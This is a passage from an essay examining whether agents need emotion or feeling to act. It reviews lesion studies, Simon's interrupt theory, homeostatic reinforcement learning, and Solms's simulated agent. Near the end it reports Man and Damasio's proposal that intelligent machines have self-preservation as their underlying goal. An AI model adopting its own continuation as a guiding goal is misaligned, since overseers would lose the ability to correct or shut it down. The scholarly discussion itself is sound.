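Studies from the 2020s mostly fit the idea of a pathway that turns value into action. Oyama, Hori and colleagues (2022), in *Chemogenetic Disconnection between the Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Rostromedial Caudate Nucleus*, gave two macaques an engineered receptor that let a drug temporarily silence selected brain cells. They silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to value rewards, in one hemisphere, and a part of the basal ganglia that receives its signals in the other. Each region could still work in one hemisphere, but the two could not work together in either. This disrupted the monkeys' ability to adjust their actions to their motivation. The experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than human strokes do, because the silencing was selective and reversible.

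Human studies are harder to interpret. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* associated stroke patients' trouble starting and maintaining everyday activities with damage to the basal ganglia and several areas of the frontal lobes. However, its group of "motivational" symptoms also included reduced emotional processing, so we can't tell whether impaired motivation or the emotional deficit stopped people from acting.

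In another experiment, people with frontotemporal dementia explored less than expected even when left in a room with their favourite food, drinks, music and magazines. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* considers four explanations, including that the patients no longer valued these things and that they could no longer turn value into action. Schmidt and colleagues' hand-grip method is better suited to telling these two apart, and repeating it with larger groups would be useful.

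### From human brains to other agents

The human evidence suggests that people act on their own initiative partly because a motivational system, running through the frontal lobes and basal ganglia, lets the expected value of an outcome influence what they do. Emotion contributes to that value and can also increase effort directly, but a person can apparently react emotionally to a reward and still not act. We can't infer from this system's role in people what every possible agent must have.

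An injury can show that a part is necessary in one design, but other designs may work without it. A petrol car won't start without spark plugs, but diesel engines have none because they ignite their fuel by compression. Damasio suggests that somatic markers arose when evolution reused a basic survival mechanism, which steered animals towards food and away from danger, to guide more complicated human decisions. If so, human decisions may depend on emotion because of what our ancestors' brains already contained, and a designer starting from something else needn't reproduce that dependence.

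The patients also lost these functions after growing up with them. An adult brain organises its habits around the signals it has, so suddenly losing one may be much more disruptive than never having had it. A system that never had the signal may have developed other ways to do the same tasks.

We also can't tell from these patients whether every real agent would need functional emotions to decide what to attend to and when to stop deliberating. They show what happens when the human way of making these decisions fails, but there may be other ways. Outside prompting restores some of the patients' activity, though only briefly, and a timer can keep prompting a machine indefinitely.

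Laplane's patients have normal intelligence and almost no initiative, which shows that competence can survive the loss of initiative. Someone might also use them to support the dominance claim, but they learned to talk, read and solve problems while they still wanted to do things. Their cases therefore leave open whether a person or a machine could acquire those abilities without ever having had initiative.

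## Emotion as a way of controlling action

Studies of brain injuries can show what people need in order to act, but engineers have asked what any agent would need. Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines between wards. It has to deliver them on time, keep its battery charged and avoid hitting anybody, and it can't plan for long because the people around it keep moving. It needs mechanisms to stop it when a child runs in front of it, decide whether charging matters more than the next delivery, and end its planning once it has a decent route. Since the 1960s, some AI researchers and philosophers have argued that emotions do such jobs in people, and that a machine with mechanisms that do the same jobs has emotions, at least in a functional sense.

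If these writers are right, the weak version of the emotion claim is true of most agents worth building. But they disagree about which function counts as emotional, and that affects how much their argument supports the claim.

### Simon's interrupt system

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer models of thinking had no emotions and pursued one motive at a time. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, largely agreed about existing programs but thought better ones could avoid both faults. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he explained human behaviour in terms of programs, assuming that people can attend to only a few things at once and so have to pursue their goals in turn.

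Most turn-taking between goals needs no emotion. Goals can wait in a queue, or each can have a regular slot, as sleep does. One activity can also satisfy several goals, as in Simon's example of a gentleman who eats legally purchased roast beef in a dinner jacket. A search can end when it succeeds, when it finds something good enough, when time runs out or when the known methods have failed. Simon called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but he treated them as ordinary ways to end a subroutine, so on his account cutting deliberation short doesn't require emotion.

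Simon identified emotion with a process that watches for urgent conditions while an agent does other work, and that can make the agent suspend or abandon that work. Sudden events, bodily needs that pass a threshold and alarming memories can all trigger it. He concluded that an agent in a dangerous world needs such a process because some goals have deadlines. Queuing goals is enough to deal with hunger, provided that hunger starts well before starvation, but not with an approaching car.

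The theory makes some sensible predictions. As a beginner on a bicycle gains practice, they should break off conversation to attend to the road less often and show fewer signs of emotion. Other people should provoke strong emotions because they are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings. The theory also explains how emotion can do harm, since a stimulus that keeps interrupting us will also interrupt our response to it. It accounts for some emotions less well. Simon admitted that it probably doesn't explain intense enjoyment of music, and it's hard to see how it applies to contentment, which doesn't seem to interrupt anything.

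An interrupt system would also give a machine a better claim to initiative than a timer does. If the hospital robot leaves its round because its battery is low, its own condition determines when it goes, without anyone telling it to charge at that moment.

### Emotion as a side effect

Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as disturbances that occur when the real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive disrupts processes produced by other motives. Sloman (1990) restated the argument in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group. He argued that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives in an unpredictable world needs certain mechanisms, and that these are "incidentally" capable of generating emotional states. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) placed their theory in the same family, in which emotions accompany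 interruptions and conflicts among goals.

Sloman credited the key idea to Simon but changed it. Simon treated the interruption mechanism itself as emotion and thought it helped the agent survive. For Sloman, such mechanisms can "incidentally" produce emotional states, much as a city with limited roads and many drivers will produce traffic jams, which are neither designed nor useful.

Sloman's argument bears on the premise that desire requires emotion, because it starts with an agent that already has many motives and derives emotions from them. If he is right, a machine with many motives of its own and limited time would be liable to emotional states, so a machine incapable of them would probably not be that sort of agent. That would preserve part of the emotion claim's conclusion. But emotion would then be a result of having many desires at once, rather than a requirement for having any,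 so an engineer wouldn't have to add it.

Sloman also thought that a nearly disembodied intelligence with the right architecture could be excited about a coming mathematical discovery and sorrowful when it failed. In his view, only the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would need a human-like physiology or a simulation of one.

### Knowing what to ignore

In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa gave emotion a different role, that of limiting what an agent considers before it acts. An agent knows far too much to consider all of it, and checking each fact for relevance would also mean considering all of it. Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers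 build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. A third robot runs out of time because it is listing all the things it should ignore.

De Sousa proposed that emotions solve this problem by controlling salience, meaning what an agent notices, which questions it asks and which inferences it draws. Someone who is afraid of the bomb thinks about the bomb rather than the walls.

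That seems right as a description of fear, but fear helps only if something has already identified the bomb as dangerous. Identifying it is a large part of the problem, which evolution and experience must have already solved in people. AI researchers have since made progress on relevance through training, without having to add fear. When a language model processes a piece of text, its "attention" layers use parameters adjusted in training to calculate how much each earlier piece should influence the result. One could call learned attention a functional emotion, but the term would then cover most neural networks now in use.

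### Needs, costs and surprises

Li and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that the question is whether machines can be intelligent without emotions, not whether intelligent machines can have them. Minsky imagined an infant's mind as a set of "proto-specialists", each responsible for a need such as food, drink or safety. Because they share one body, each suppresses the others, so a need only slightly stronger than the rest can take control and keep the infant from dithering.

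He also described using an emotion on himself. When he grew bored and sleepy while working on a problem, he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it, and the anger kept him working for a while. The real competitor had never shown any interest in that sort of problem. The anger controlled his action, but a mind that could stay awake just by deciding to would not have needed it.

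In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A world model predicts what a sequence of actions would lead to, and a cost module scores the prediction. One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is fixed and measures immediate discomfort, such as a low battery. The other part is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic costs. Li and colleagues report that LeCun identified machine emotions with these two signals and concluded that autonomous agents would inevitably have emotions. For example, a robot near the top of a staircase has a low intrinsic cost because it has suffered no damage, but its critic predicts a high one, which in LeCun's terms is the equivalent of fear.

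In LeCun's account emotions rank outcomes, whereas in Simon's they interrupt one activity so that the system can switch to another. A system could do either without the other, so two engineers might agree that agents need emotions and still build quite different systems.

Reinforcement learning already contains quantities that fit LeCun's description. Besides the reward itself, many systems keep a value estimate, *V*, which is the total future reward they expect from their present situation. After each step, the system calculates a prediction error:

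error = reward + γ*V*(new situation) − *V*(old situation)

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot with a low battery expects a future reward of 5. It turns a corner and gets no reward yet, but it sees a charger and raises its estimate to 9. If γ is 1, the error is 0 + 9 − 5 = 4. If the robot instead finds the corridor blocked and its estimate falls to 2, the error is −3. The system uses these errors to correct its earlier estimates.

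Researchers have mapped reward onto pleasure and pain, expected good and bad outcomes onto hope and fear, and positive and negative prediction errors onto joy and distress. Some human evidence supports the last mapping. Robb Rutledge and colleagues found in 2014 that people's happiness during a gambling game depended on recent expectations and prediction errors, not on how much they had won overall. This helps explain human moods, but it doesn't show that every system that computes prediction errors has moods.

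Prediction errors also map onto only some emotions. Anger, for example, usually depends on who was at fault, and a prediction error is a single number with no information about fault. Other models explicitly represent how a system interprets events. Li and colleagues describe one called EMA, which keeps revising its emotional state as it compares progress with its goals, checks for threats and detects unexpected outcomes. That state influences whether it keeps, adjusts or drops a goal. This is closer to what Goldenberg and Gross mean by an emotion, because the response depends on how the system interprets an event.

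### A hungry and thirsty agent

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how an agent's needs could generate its rewards. Each need has a set-point, such as a normal body temperature or blood sugar level. The agent's drive, *D*, combines its distances from all the set-points:

*D* = ( Σ | set-point − current level |ⁿ )^(1/*m*)

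The sum runs over all needs, and *n* and *m* are numbers the modeller chooses. The reward for an action is the fall in drive it produces.

If an agent is 4 units short of energy and 2 units short of water, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 3, its drive is the cube root of 4⁴ + 2⁴ = 272, or 6.479. If it eats two units, both shortages are 2, and the drive falls to the cube root of 32, or 3.175, so the reward is about 3.30. If it drinks two units instead, it is no longer thirsty, but the drive falls only to the cube root of 256, or 6.350, so the reward is about 0.13.

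The same drink would have earned 2.52 if the agent hadn't been hungry, so hunger removed about 95% of its value. A single formula thus has the same effect as Minsky's mutual suppression. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, including hunger that inhibits sexual behaviour. The agent's priorities also change as it eats. After three units of food, it is 1 unit short of energy and 2 short of water. Another unit of food would then earn 0.05 and a unit of water 1.31, so an agent that compares the two will switch to drinking without a separate mechanism to interrupt the meal.

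These effects depend on the exponents. Keramati and Gutkin require *n* to be greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. With both equal to 1, drive would just be the sum of the shortages, and two units of food or of water would each earn 2. (They say that this case gives the ordinary straight-line distance, but that is true only when there is a single need.)

The agent also has to prefer early rewards to late ones. Otherwise any route from these shortages to complete satisfaction would earn 6.48 in total, and the agent would have no reason to eat first. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, when the agent discounts later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps it closest to its set-points over time. They compare the agent to someone on an hour's walk down a hill who wants to avoid height, especially early on, and so should descend quickly and stay at the bottom as long as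 possible.

Such an agent can learn to act before a need arises. Animals that repeatedly receive alcohol after a warning cue learn to raise their body temperature in time to offset the cooling that alcohol causes. If no alcohol follows the cue, they overheat. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to normal over the whole episode.

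The reward can also be a poor measure of the need. Thirsty animals kept pecking a key that put water in their mouths, but did not learn to peck one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by basing the reward on the benefit that taste and smell predict. This would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

The drive in this model meets a loose definition of functional emotion, since it ranks needs and biases choice. The agent's goals are also endogenous, because they come from its own shortages. But the agent can't choose to prefer being cold, so it doesn't set its own ends.

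### What engineers have built

Li and colleagues rated twelve functions of artificial emotion by how far engineers had developed them.

| Rating | Functions |
|---|---|
| Mature | Producing output in a requested emotional tone |
| Partial | Social robots' emotional expressions; training on human preferences; memory that favours emotionally important events |
| Early | Rewards that act like anxiety or relief; emotional dimensions that a model discovers for itself; emotional control of attention or strategy |
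| Absent | Truthful reports of a system's own affect; agreed tests; internal needs; a safety mechanism that shuts down excessive emotions; a complete system that combines these functions |

Displaying emotion is the only mature function of emotion in artificial systems. A program can write a cheerful message without any corresponding internal state that influences what it does next, so we learn little from this success about emotion as a way of controlling action.

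Internal needs probably should not count as absent. Keramati and Gutkin had simulated agents with such needs by 2014, *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extended the approach in 2024, and Solms's artificial agent has several needs. All of these are research prototypes, but Li and colleagues' own criteria place single-laboratory prototypes under "Early".

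There isn't much evidence yet that adding emotion improves control. Li and colleagues report that a memory system with emotional labels scored 51.1% on one dataset and 89.3% on another, compared with 46.1% and 80.0% without the labels. But the system was built to recognise emotions, a task where emotional labels ought to help. In another study, emotional states changed how fast a robot moved and how long it took to finish, but a difference in speed isn't necessarily an improvement.

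In *A Computational Study on Emotions and Temperament in Multi-Agent Systems*, Barteneva, Lau and Reis (2008) gave simulated robots temperaments such as "choleric" and "phlegmatic", and concluded that temperament strongly influenced performance. But the temperaments also had different motor and sensor settings, which could easily affect how well a robot gets through a maze.

Li and colleagues' most relevant example is an iCub humanoid robot that moves more cautiously, and less often, as its battery runs down. They call this behavior "anxiety-like" and stress that nobody programmed it as an emotion. Phones also dim their screens when their batteries are low, but hardly anyone would describe that as anxiety.

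### Whether a scheduler would do as well

The most obvious objection is that ordinary software can do these jobs. An operating system keeps a list of tasks, gives some priority over others, interrupts a task when a more urgent one arrives, and can stop a calculation that takes too long. Simon's interrupt system looks much like this.

A driverless taxi is a harder case for the view that agents need emotions. It has several goals, including arriving, obeying the law and not hurting anyone, and it has fractions of a second to react to unpredictable people. Its software can cope by scoring possible routes and braking when a collision looks likely. A defender of the weak version can call this scoring and braking the taxi's functional emotion, which makes the requirement true but very easy to meet. If the defender instead says that the taxi has no emotion, the argument from limited time and many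 goals must be wrong.

The Go program AlphaGo creates a similar difficulty for LeCun. It includes a network that estimates how likely it is to win from a given position, which is roughly what LeCun's critic does. If learned predictions of good and bad outcomes are emotions, then AlphaGo has emotions, even though Li and colleagues mention it as a system that succeeds with no emotional mechanism.

Goldenberg and Gross's account avoids this problem because it requires an emotion to reorganise thinking and action for a while, not just to switch tasks. An operating system that switches tasks does the second task exactly as it would have done anyway. So a useful test for a functional emotion is whether one internal state changes perception, memory and planning together, and persists for some time. Researchers could check this by altering the state directly and looking for the effects, as some have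 done with emotion representations in the language model Claude. On this stricter definition, the taxi and AlphaGo probably do their tasks without emotions.

Another objection is that a single utility function could replace all these emotional mechanisms. Keramati and Gutkin's drive is already close to one, since it reduces every need to a single number. In *Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations*, Berga (2026) gives simulated characters emotions, but the formula for choosing their actions adds up scores for values, social norms, honesty and fairness, with no separate term for emotion.

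This objection works against the idea that emotion is needed for ranking, but less well against Simon, because a utility function doesn't determine what to notice or when to stop calculating. A designer could include the time and computation that thinking takes in the function, but working out whether further thought is worthwhile also takes thought. At some point the agent needs a rule it follows without deliberating. That rule might be an emotion, but it might also be a fixed time limit or a habit acquired in training.

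In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that programmers gave to parts of their programs before showing that those parts understood anything. He suggested giving the same part a meaningless name and seeing whether it still looked impressive. Artificial emotions can be tested in a similar way. If we rename the iCub's anxiety "low-power mode", we lose none of what we know about the robot. Renaming the EMA model's emotions would lose more, because they depend on several interpretations of an event and affect what happens to the model's goals, and the word "emotion" summarises that combination fairly well.

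### McCarthy's case against robot emotions

John McCarthy replied to Sloman and Croucher in *Making Robots Conscious of Their Mental States* in the mid-1990s. He denied that intelligent robots would automatically get human-like emotions. He thought such emotions could be built, but that this would take a special effort separate from making robots intelligent, and he advised against it.

McCarthy's view of what emotions do was close to de Sousa's. He held that people reason mainly with the ideas they are conscious of, and that emotions affect which ideas those are. An angry person thinks about the target of their anger and ways to attack it. But people often draw conclusions they would have rejected if some further fact had come to mind. De Sousa held that this narrowing of attention lets us act in time. McCarthy emphasised that it can lead us to the wrong conclusion, and saw no need to copy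 the human version of it in machines.

Both could be right, since narrowing attention helps when time is short and the emotion fits the situation, and does harm otherwise. A designer would want the robot to narrow its attention in an emergency and widen it again afterwards, which people find difficult. McCarthy and Sloman also disagree less than they seem to. Sloman accepted that a full range of human emotions would need human physiology or a simulation of it, which sounds a lot like McCarthy's special effort. They still disagree about whether any sufficiently busy mind would have the disturbances Sloman described.

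McCarthy also objected to giving robots emotions on social grounds. If robots were visibly sad, bored or angry, people would start to treat them as persons, beginning with children, and he thought human society was complicated enough already. This is mainly a reason not to build robots that display emotions, since a hidden variable that makes a robot cautious at the top of a staircase needn't make people sympathize with it.

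*Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray, 2017) takes a position between these two. It draws on the ancient Stoics, who tried to govern their emotional responses rather than have none, and describes an agent with "carefully calibrated" affective capabilities. For example, the agent might have some sense of regret after choosing among bad options, meaning that it remembers the choice and its responsibility for the result, and tries to find a better option next time. Li and colleagues similarly recommend mild emotional states that an outside mechanism can switch off. They mention the worry that a system with negative emotions might attend to its own internal state and neglect its task, which resembles Simon's point about persistent interruptions.

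### What feeling would add

The engineering argument establishes that an agent with several goals and limited time in an unpredictable world needs mechanisms for noticing urgent events, comparing its needs and ending deliberation. It doesn't establish that a single emotional mechanism must do all of this, and it doesn't apply to an agent with one goal and plenty of time. Mogensen's Artemis, the self-governing agent without affect, would probably need these mechanisms if anyone built her for the real world, but it isn't obvious that she would need emotions in Goldenberg and Gross's sense.

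Simon's account of feeling counts against the strong version of the emotion claim. He thought that an urgent event first interrupts a person's current goals, that this can then arouse the body, and that the arousal produces the feeling. The feeling therefore comes too late to cause the interruption. Simon didn't defend this order at length and said he would largely ignore feelings, but he did cite evidence that animals still behave emotionally after losing many of the nerve connections that produce bodily arousal. This fits the later finding that people with pure autonomic failure do well at the Iowa card game.

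Sloman thought that feeling an emotion requires additional mechanisms for self-monitoring. Engineers can build these too. For example, a robot could record each interruption, classify it as alarming or welcome, and use the record to predict its own behaviour. This still leaves the original question of whether the robot would feel alarmed, which the argument about deadlines and competing goals does not help to answer.

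Ranking needs seems to depend little on feeling, since anyone can work out the hungry and thirsty agent's choice with pencil and paper, and the calculation involves no hunger or thirst. Solms would object that different kinds of need have no common scale, so an agent has to feel them to compare them. Keramati and Gutkin's formula does require someone to decide how much water is equivalent to one unit of energy. But evolution could have settled that for animals through a process that requires no feeling, as Keramati and Gutkin suggest it settled the set-points and exponents.

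## The claim that voluntary action requires feeling

Solms's objection that an agent has to feel its needs to compare them is part of a longer argument for the strong version of the emotion claim. According to this argument, a creature without felt affect can have reflexes, instincts and habits, but it can't act voluntarily. Damasio holds a similar view. He thinks consciousness makes the difference between organisms that act "deliberately and knowingly" and ones that act "automatically and blindly" (quoted in Closer To Truth's *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*).

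Solms and colleagues set out the argument in September 2026. They are building an artificial agent that they think could feel, so they weren't trying to show that machines can't have a will.

### Suffocating in a burning building

Every organism has to keep certain bodily conditions within limits. A person's core temperature should stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and an overheated person sweats without deciding to. Breathing also adjusts automatically, which works well in ordinary air but doesn't help in a burning building, where there is too little oxygen and too much carbon dioxide. Solms and colleagues imagine animals caught there with only their inborn responses. Their behaviour becomes more random, and a few happen to do something that saves them. If that action has a genetic basis, it may eventually become a new instinct, but by then the other animals have already died.

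Animals that feel suffocation have a better chance. The feeling eases as they move towards cleaner air and gets worse as they move away, so they can change direction before it is too late. Solms and colleagues call this the basis of choice. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Inborn responses fail in situations unlike those that shaped them.
2. To cope with a new situation, an organism must register whether its actions are making things better or worse for it.
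3. It has several needs that it can't add into one total, and it can't attend to them all at once, so one has to take priority.
4. Registering the prioritised need as good or bad is feeling.
5. Voluntary action is action guided by this registering.

It follows that voluntary action requires feeling. A need's priority depends on opportunity as well as urgency. For example, someone at a long lecture may notice a full bladder only when the lecture ends and they can go to the toilet, unless the need becomes acute.

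The controversial step is the one from registering a need to feeling it. Solms and colleagues defend it by listing features of the registered state. It is subjective, because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal and not for the universe. It has a distinct quality, because suffocating differs in kind from overheating. It is selective, because only the prioritised need gets the animal's attention. They conclude that a state with these features is a feeling.

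### An agent that can't observe its own body

The agent that Solms and colleagues are developing moves around a very simple virtual world. It has three needs and "survives" by finding resources that meet them. One part of the software simulates the world and the agent's body, and another part makes decisions. At each step, the simulation supplies sensory readings and the decision-making part returns an action. The decision-making part has no access to the true levels of the needs, so it must infer them. Solms and colleagues call the boundary between the two parts a Markov blanket. The agent's body is outside the blanket, along with the rest of the world.

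Several of the same researchers, including Solms, describe closely related agents in two engineering papers. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to manage hunger, thirst and oxygen on a six-by-six grid, and dies if any of them runs out. Drinking relieves thirst, but it puts the agent under water, where three steps would use up a full supply of oxygen. The agent looks three steps ahead and favours plans with a low expected free energy:

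expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how much the agent's predicted readings differ from its preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how unclear its readings would be even if it knew its true condition.

Suppose an agent in the burning building prefers its oxygen sensor to read "enough" 90% of the time. It predicts that the sensor would read "enough" 80% of the time at a window and 30% if the agent stayed where it was. The risk of going to the window is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04, and the risk of staying is about 1.03. If the sensor is right 90% of the time in both places, the ambiguity of each plan is about 0.33. The agent favours the window because its total is lower, at 0.37 compared with 1.36 for staying.

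How strongly it favours the window depends on another number, its confidence in its plans. If this number is 1, the agent would choose the window about 73% of the time, and if it is 4, about 98%. In the engineering papers, this number is fixed. Solms and colleagues' agent adjusts its confidence as it acts, and they suggest that its changing confidence in its own survival is the physical basis of its affect.

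Prioritising needs helps such agents. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the same total accuracy to divide among their bodily sensors. One spread it evenly, so that each sensor was right 65% of the time. The other raised accuracy to 90% for whichever need it estimated to be most urgent, which left about 57% for the rest. Over 11 layouts of food and water, the agent that prioritised survived 41% of episodes, compared with 20% for the agent that spread accuracy evenly. An agent that focused on its *least* urgent need did worse than both, so the benefit came from focusing on the right need.

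Neither engineering paper uses feeling to explain its results. The numbers for accuracy, estimated need and expected free energy are enough to explain what the agents do.

### A test the agent has not taken

Researchers have tested for hedonic place preference in animals as simple as zebrafish, which learn to prefer places where they have received drugs such as cocaine. Evolution can't have prepared the fish to look for these drugs, so the natural explanation is that they like or want the feeling. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness in Kathmandu, researchers chose hedonic place preference as the single test that gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious. Solms and colleagues stress that the poll was informal and doesn't make it the best test.

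Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass the test. They report no experiment or data, although their abstract can give the impression that the agent has already passed. In their prediction, experimenters take a signal that has always come with food and put it in a place that has none. The agent would infer that the place offers a chance to satisfy its hunger, give hunger priority there, and keep returning. As its hunger grew, its bodily readings would eventually outweigh the misleading signal, and it would stop.

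They expect critics to say that this would only show that a programmer can hijack a reward signal. They reply that human addiction could be described the same way, and that it is unreasonable to demand behaviour with no mechanism behind it. That's fair, but it means the evidence has to come from the mechanism, which they accept. They imagine a "zombie", a machine that feels nothing, with a faulty sensor that reports cocaine as nutritious. The machine would pass the test and soon run out of fuel. They therefore admit that passing alone gives no concrete evidence about whether an agent has experiences.

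A second zombie in their paper is less helpful. It has no felt uncertainty, and it stops going to the place because it detects at once that there is no food there. That difference comes from its better sensors, not from its lack of feeling. The relevant comparison is a machine without feeling that has the same poor sensors and changing estimates as their agent. It would visit the place, its need for food would grow, and it would leave at exactly the same moment.

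The test is also better evidence of feeling in fish than in software. Solms and colleagues say that even before testing zebrafish, we have reason to suspect that they feel. Like all vertebrates, zebrafish have separate brain circuits for eating from hunger and eating for taste, and in people eating for taste is associated with pleasure. The artificial agent shares no such circuits with us, so if it passed, we would lack the biological similarity that makes the behaviour persuasive in fish.

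### Whether registering a need means feeling it

It is hard to deny that inborn responses fail in new situations, or that it is useful to know whether one's actions are working. But machines can have that knowledge without any obvious feeling. In the 1940s, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device with four connected units, each with a moving magnet. When a disturbance pushed a magnet too far from its central position, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical settings at random until the magnets settled. Ashby didn't need to foresee the disturbance. Much like the animals in the fire, the homeostat detected that something was wrong and tried alternatives until one worked, but hardly anyone thinks it felt distress.

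Solms and colleagues can answer that the homeostat doesn't predict anything or decide which need matters most, so it makes no choices. The agents in the engineering papers do both. If those agents feel nothing, then an agent can explore, compare its needs and choose without feeling.

The remaining option is that these agents do feel, since they have everything that a feeling consists of. This is consistent, and some of what Solms and colleagues write suggests it. But if feeling is just the function of registering a prioritised need from behind a Markov blanket, the strong version of the emotion claim becomes a form of the weak version, because any engineer who builds the function has also built the feeling. If feeling is something more than the function, the burning building example doesn't show that an animal needs feeling, because registering the change in the air would be enough to get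 the animal out.

Solms and colleagues offer a reason to think that feeling and function go together. If one person's experience of red were swapped for another's experience of green, both might behave as before, but if one person's pleasure were swapped for another's pain, they would surely start making choices that would kill them. In a footnote, they concede that this shows only that *if* an affect is conscious, there are limits on what it can be like. It doesn't show that a state with the same effects has to be conscious.

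People can also act on a need that they don't feel. Carbon monoxide causes little or no sense of suffocation, so someone with a leaking boiler may feel well when the alarm goes off and still walk outside voluntarily. A defender of the strong version could say that they must be afraid of the gas, but many people leave calmly. It's more plausible that nobody would care about the alarm if they had never felt anything. That might be true of human beings, but it concerns how we come to care about staying alive, and the example of the burning building doesn't show that every agent has to come to care in the same way.

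### Uncertainty and the feeling of free will

Solms and colleagues also connect voluntary action to ignorance. Their agent is deterministic, in that its program runs the same way every time. But the agent is uncertain about its needs and the results of its actions, and Solms and colleagues equate this "subjective non-determinism" with deliberate choice. They think an agent that knew the true state of its body, its surroundings and its own workings would see events unfold mechanically and have no feeling of free will.

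That could explain why choice feels open to us. It's less convincing as an account of what choice requires, since an agent that knew exactly how hungry and thirsty it was would still have to decide whether to eat or drink first. In one check, Grimbly and colleagues took a version of their agent in which estimated hunger and thirst determine how strongly it prefers food and water, and substituted the true levels for the estimates. Survival didn't change on any of the eleven original layouts. The agent still had to estimate its condition for other purposes, so this wasn't a test of perfect knowledge, but setting priorities didn't depend on the agent being unsure of its needs.

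The two engineering papers also make it harder to infer a mechanism from behaviour. An agent can respond to thirst by sensing thirst more accurately or by wanting water more. On the original layouts, the first method raised average survival from 56% to 83% of an episode, and both together raised it to 94%. With the second alone, average survival was 67%, but the data were too uncertain to rule out no effect. On 72 further layouts, both methods helped on average. Grimbly and colleagues point out that we therefore can't identify the mechanism an animal uses by fitting a model to its behaviour. If we can't use behaviour to distinguish these two calculations, we can hardly use it to establish whether a feeling accompanies either of them.

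### Whether needs add up

Solms and colleagues argue that needs have no common scale because eight-tenths of overheating isn't the same as eight-tenths of suffocation. If an animal added these two needs, each 8 out of 10, into a total of 16 out of 20, it could halve the total by escaping the flames and then suffocate. They suggest that this separateness of needs might be the evolutionary basis of qualia, the qualities that experiences have.

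This is a good argument against a plain sum, but there are other ways to combine needs. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes a large shortage count for more than several small ones. A designer can also add strict limits. In one version of the October agent, food scores −500 once thirst becomes critical, so eating can't make up for dehydration. Grimbly and colleagues' August agent even puts its needs on a common scale, expressing each as a fraction of its range, and gives priority to the largest. It would therefore treat eight-tenths of hunger and eight-tenths of suffocation as equally urgent.

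In another footnote, Solms and colleagues accept that an agent must in the end compare plans by a single quantity, which for their agent is expected free energy. They say this doesn't undermine their argument, because the model behind the quantity keeps the needs distinct and ensures that the agent meets each of them. This isn't a contradiction, but if a calculation can keep needs distinct and still produce one number, an agent doesn't have to feel its needs to choose between them. A hospital database, for example, keeps weight and height in separate columns and never adds them, and we don't suppose that it experiences the difference.

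### Bodies that can come to harm

Another defence of the strong version starts from what an agent has to lose. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out *whose* goals they are. They think an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as the goal underlying its others, and they ask what would let it care about what it does. They propose building robots that regulate their own condition, as living things do, using soft materials and software that combines information from several senses.

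Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that such a robot would need to understand its internal state to notice threats to its existence. On this view, feelings signal that something needs repair. In Science News' *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio says that robots would need "a bit of vulnerability" to be conscious. He thinks a machine that could sense harmful deviations in its own state would be on the way to having feelings. In 2019, Man and Damasio cautiously predicted "equivalents to feeling" and a source of motivation "akin to" feelings, which a functional emotion could provide.

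In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, and so doubts that software could be enough. A cell continually rebuilds its own parts and boundary, a process biologists call autopoiesis, whereas a car factory makes cars but doesn't make itself. Living things therefore have something at stake at every level, down to their individual cells, and their goals typically come from within. Seth thinks AI agents may have only a weaker kind of agency, which depends on how an observer describes them.

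Solms and colleagues claim that their agent has endogenous goals and skin in the game in Seth's sense. They contrast it with a language model, which can give a false answer without endangering itself. They present Seth as accepting that robots with non-biological needs would be artificially alive and conscious. But Seth says only that physical robots could have real needs for energy and repair, but not autopoiesis. He treats life as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, so even an artificially living machine might feel nothing.

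Their agent isn't a physical robot either. Seth points out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and by the same reasoning, simulated hunger may not make anything hungry. When the August agent died in its virtual world, the program started another episode, up to a hundred per run, and the agent kept what it had learned about its sensors. It's hard to see this as the "oblivion" that Solms and colleagues describe. They could reply that dying is real enough from the agent's side of the Markov blanket. That reply works if computation is sufficient for experience, which Seth denies.

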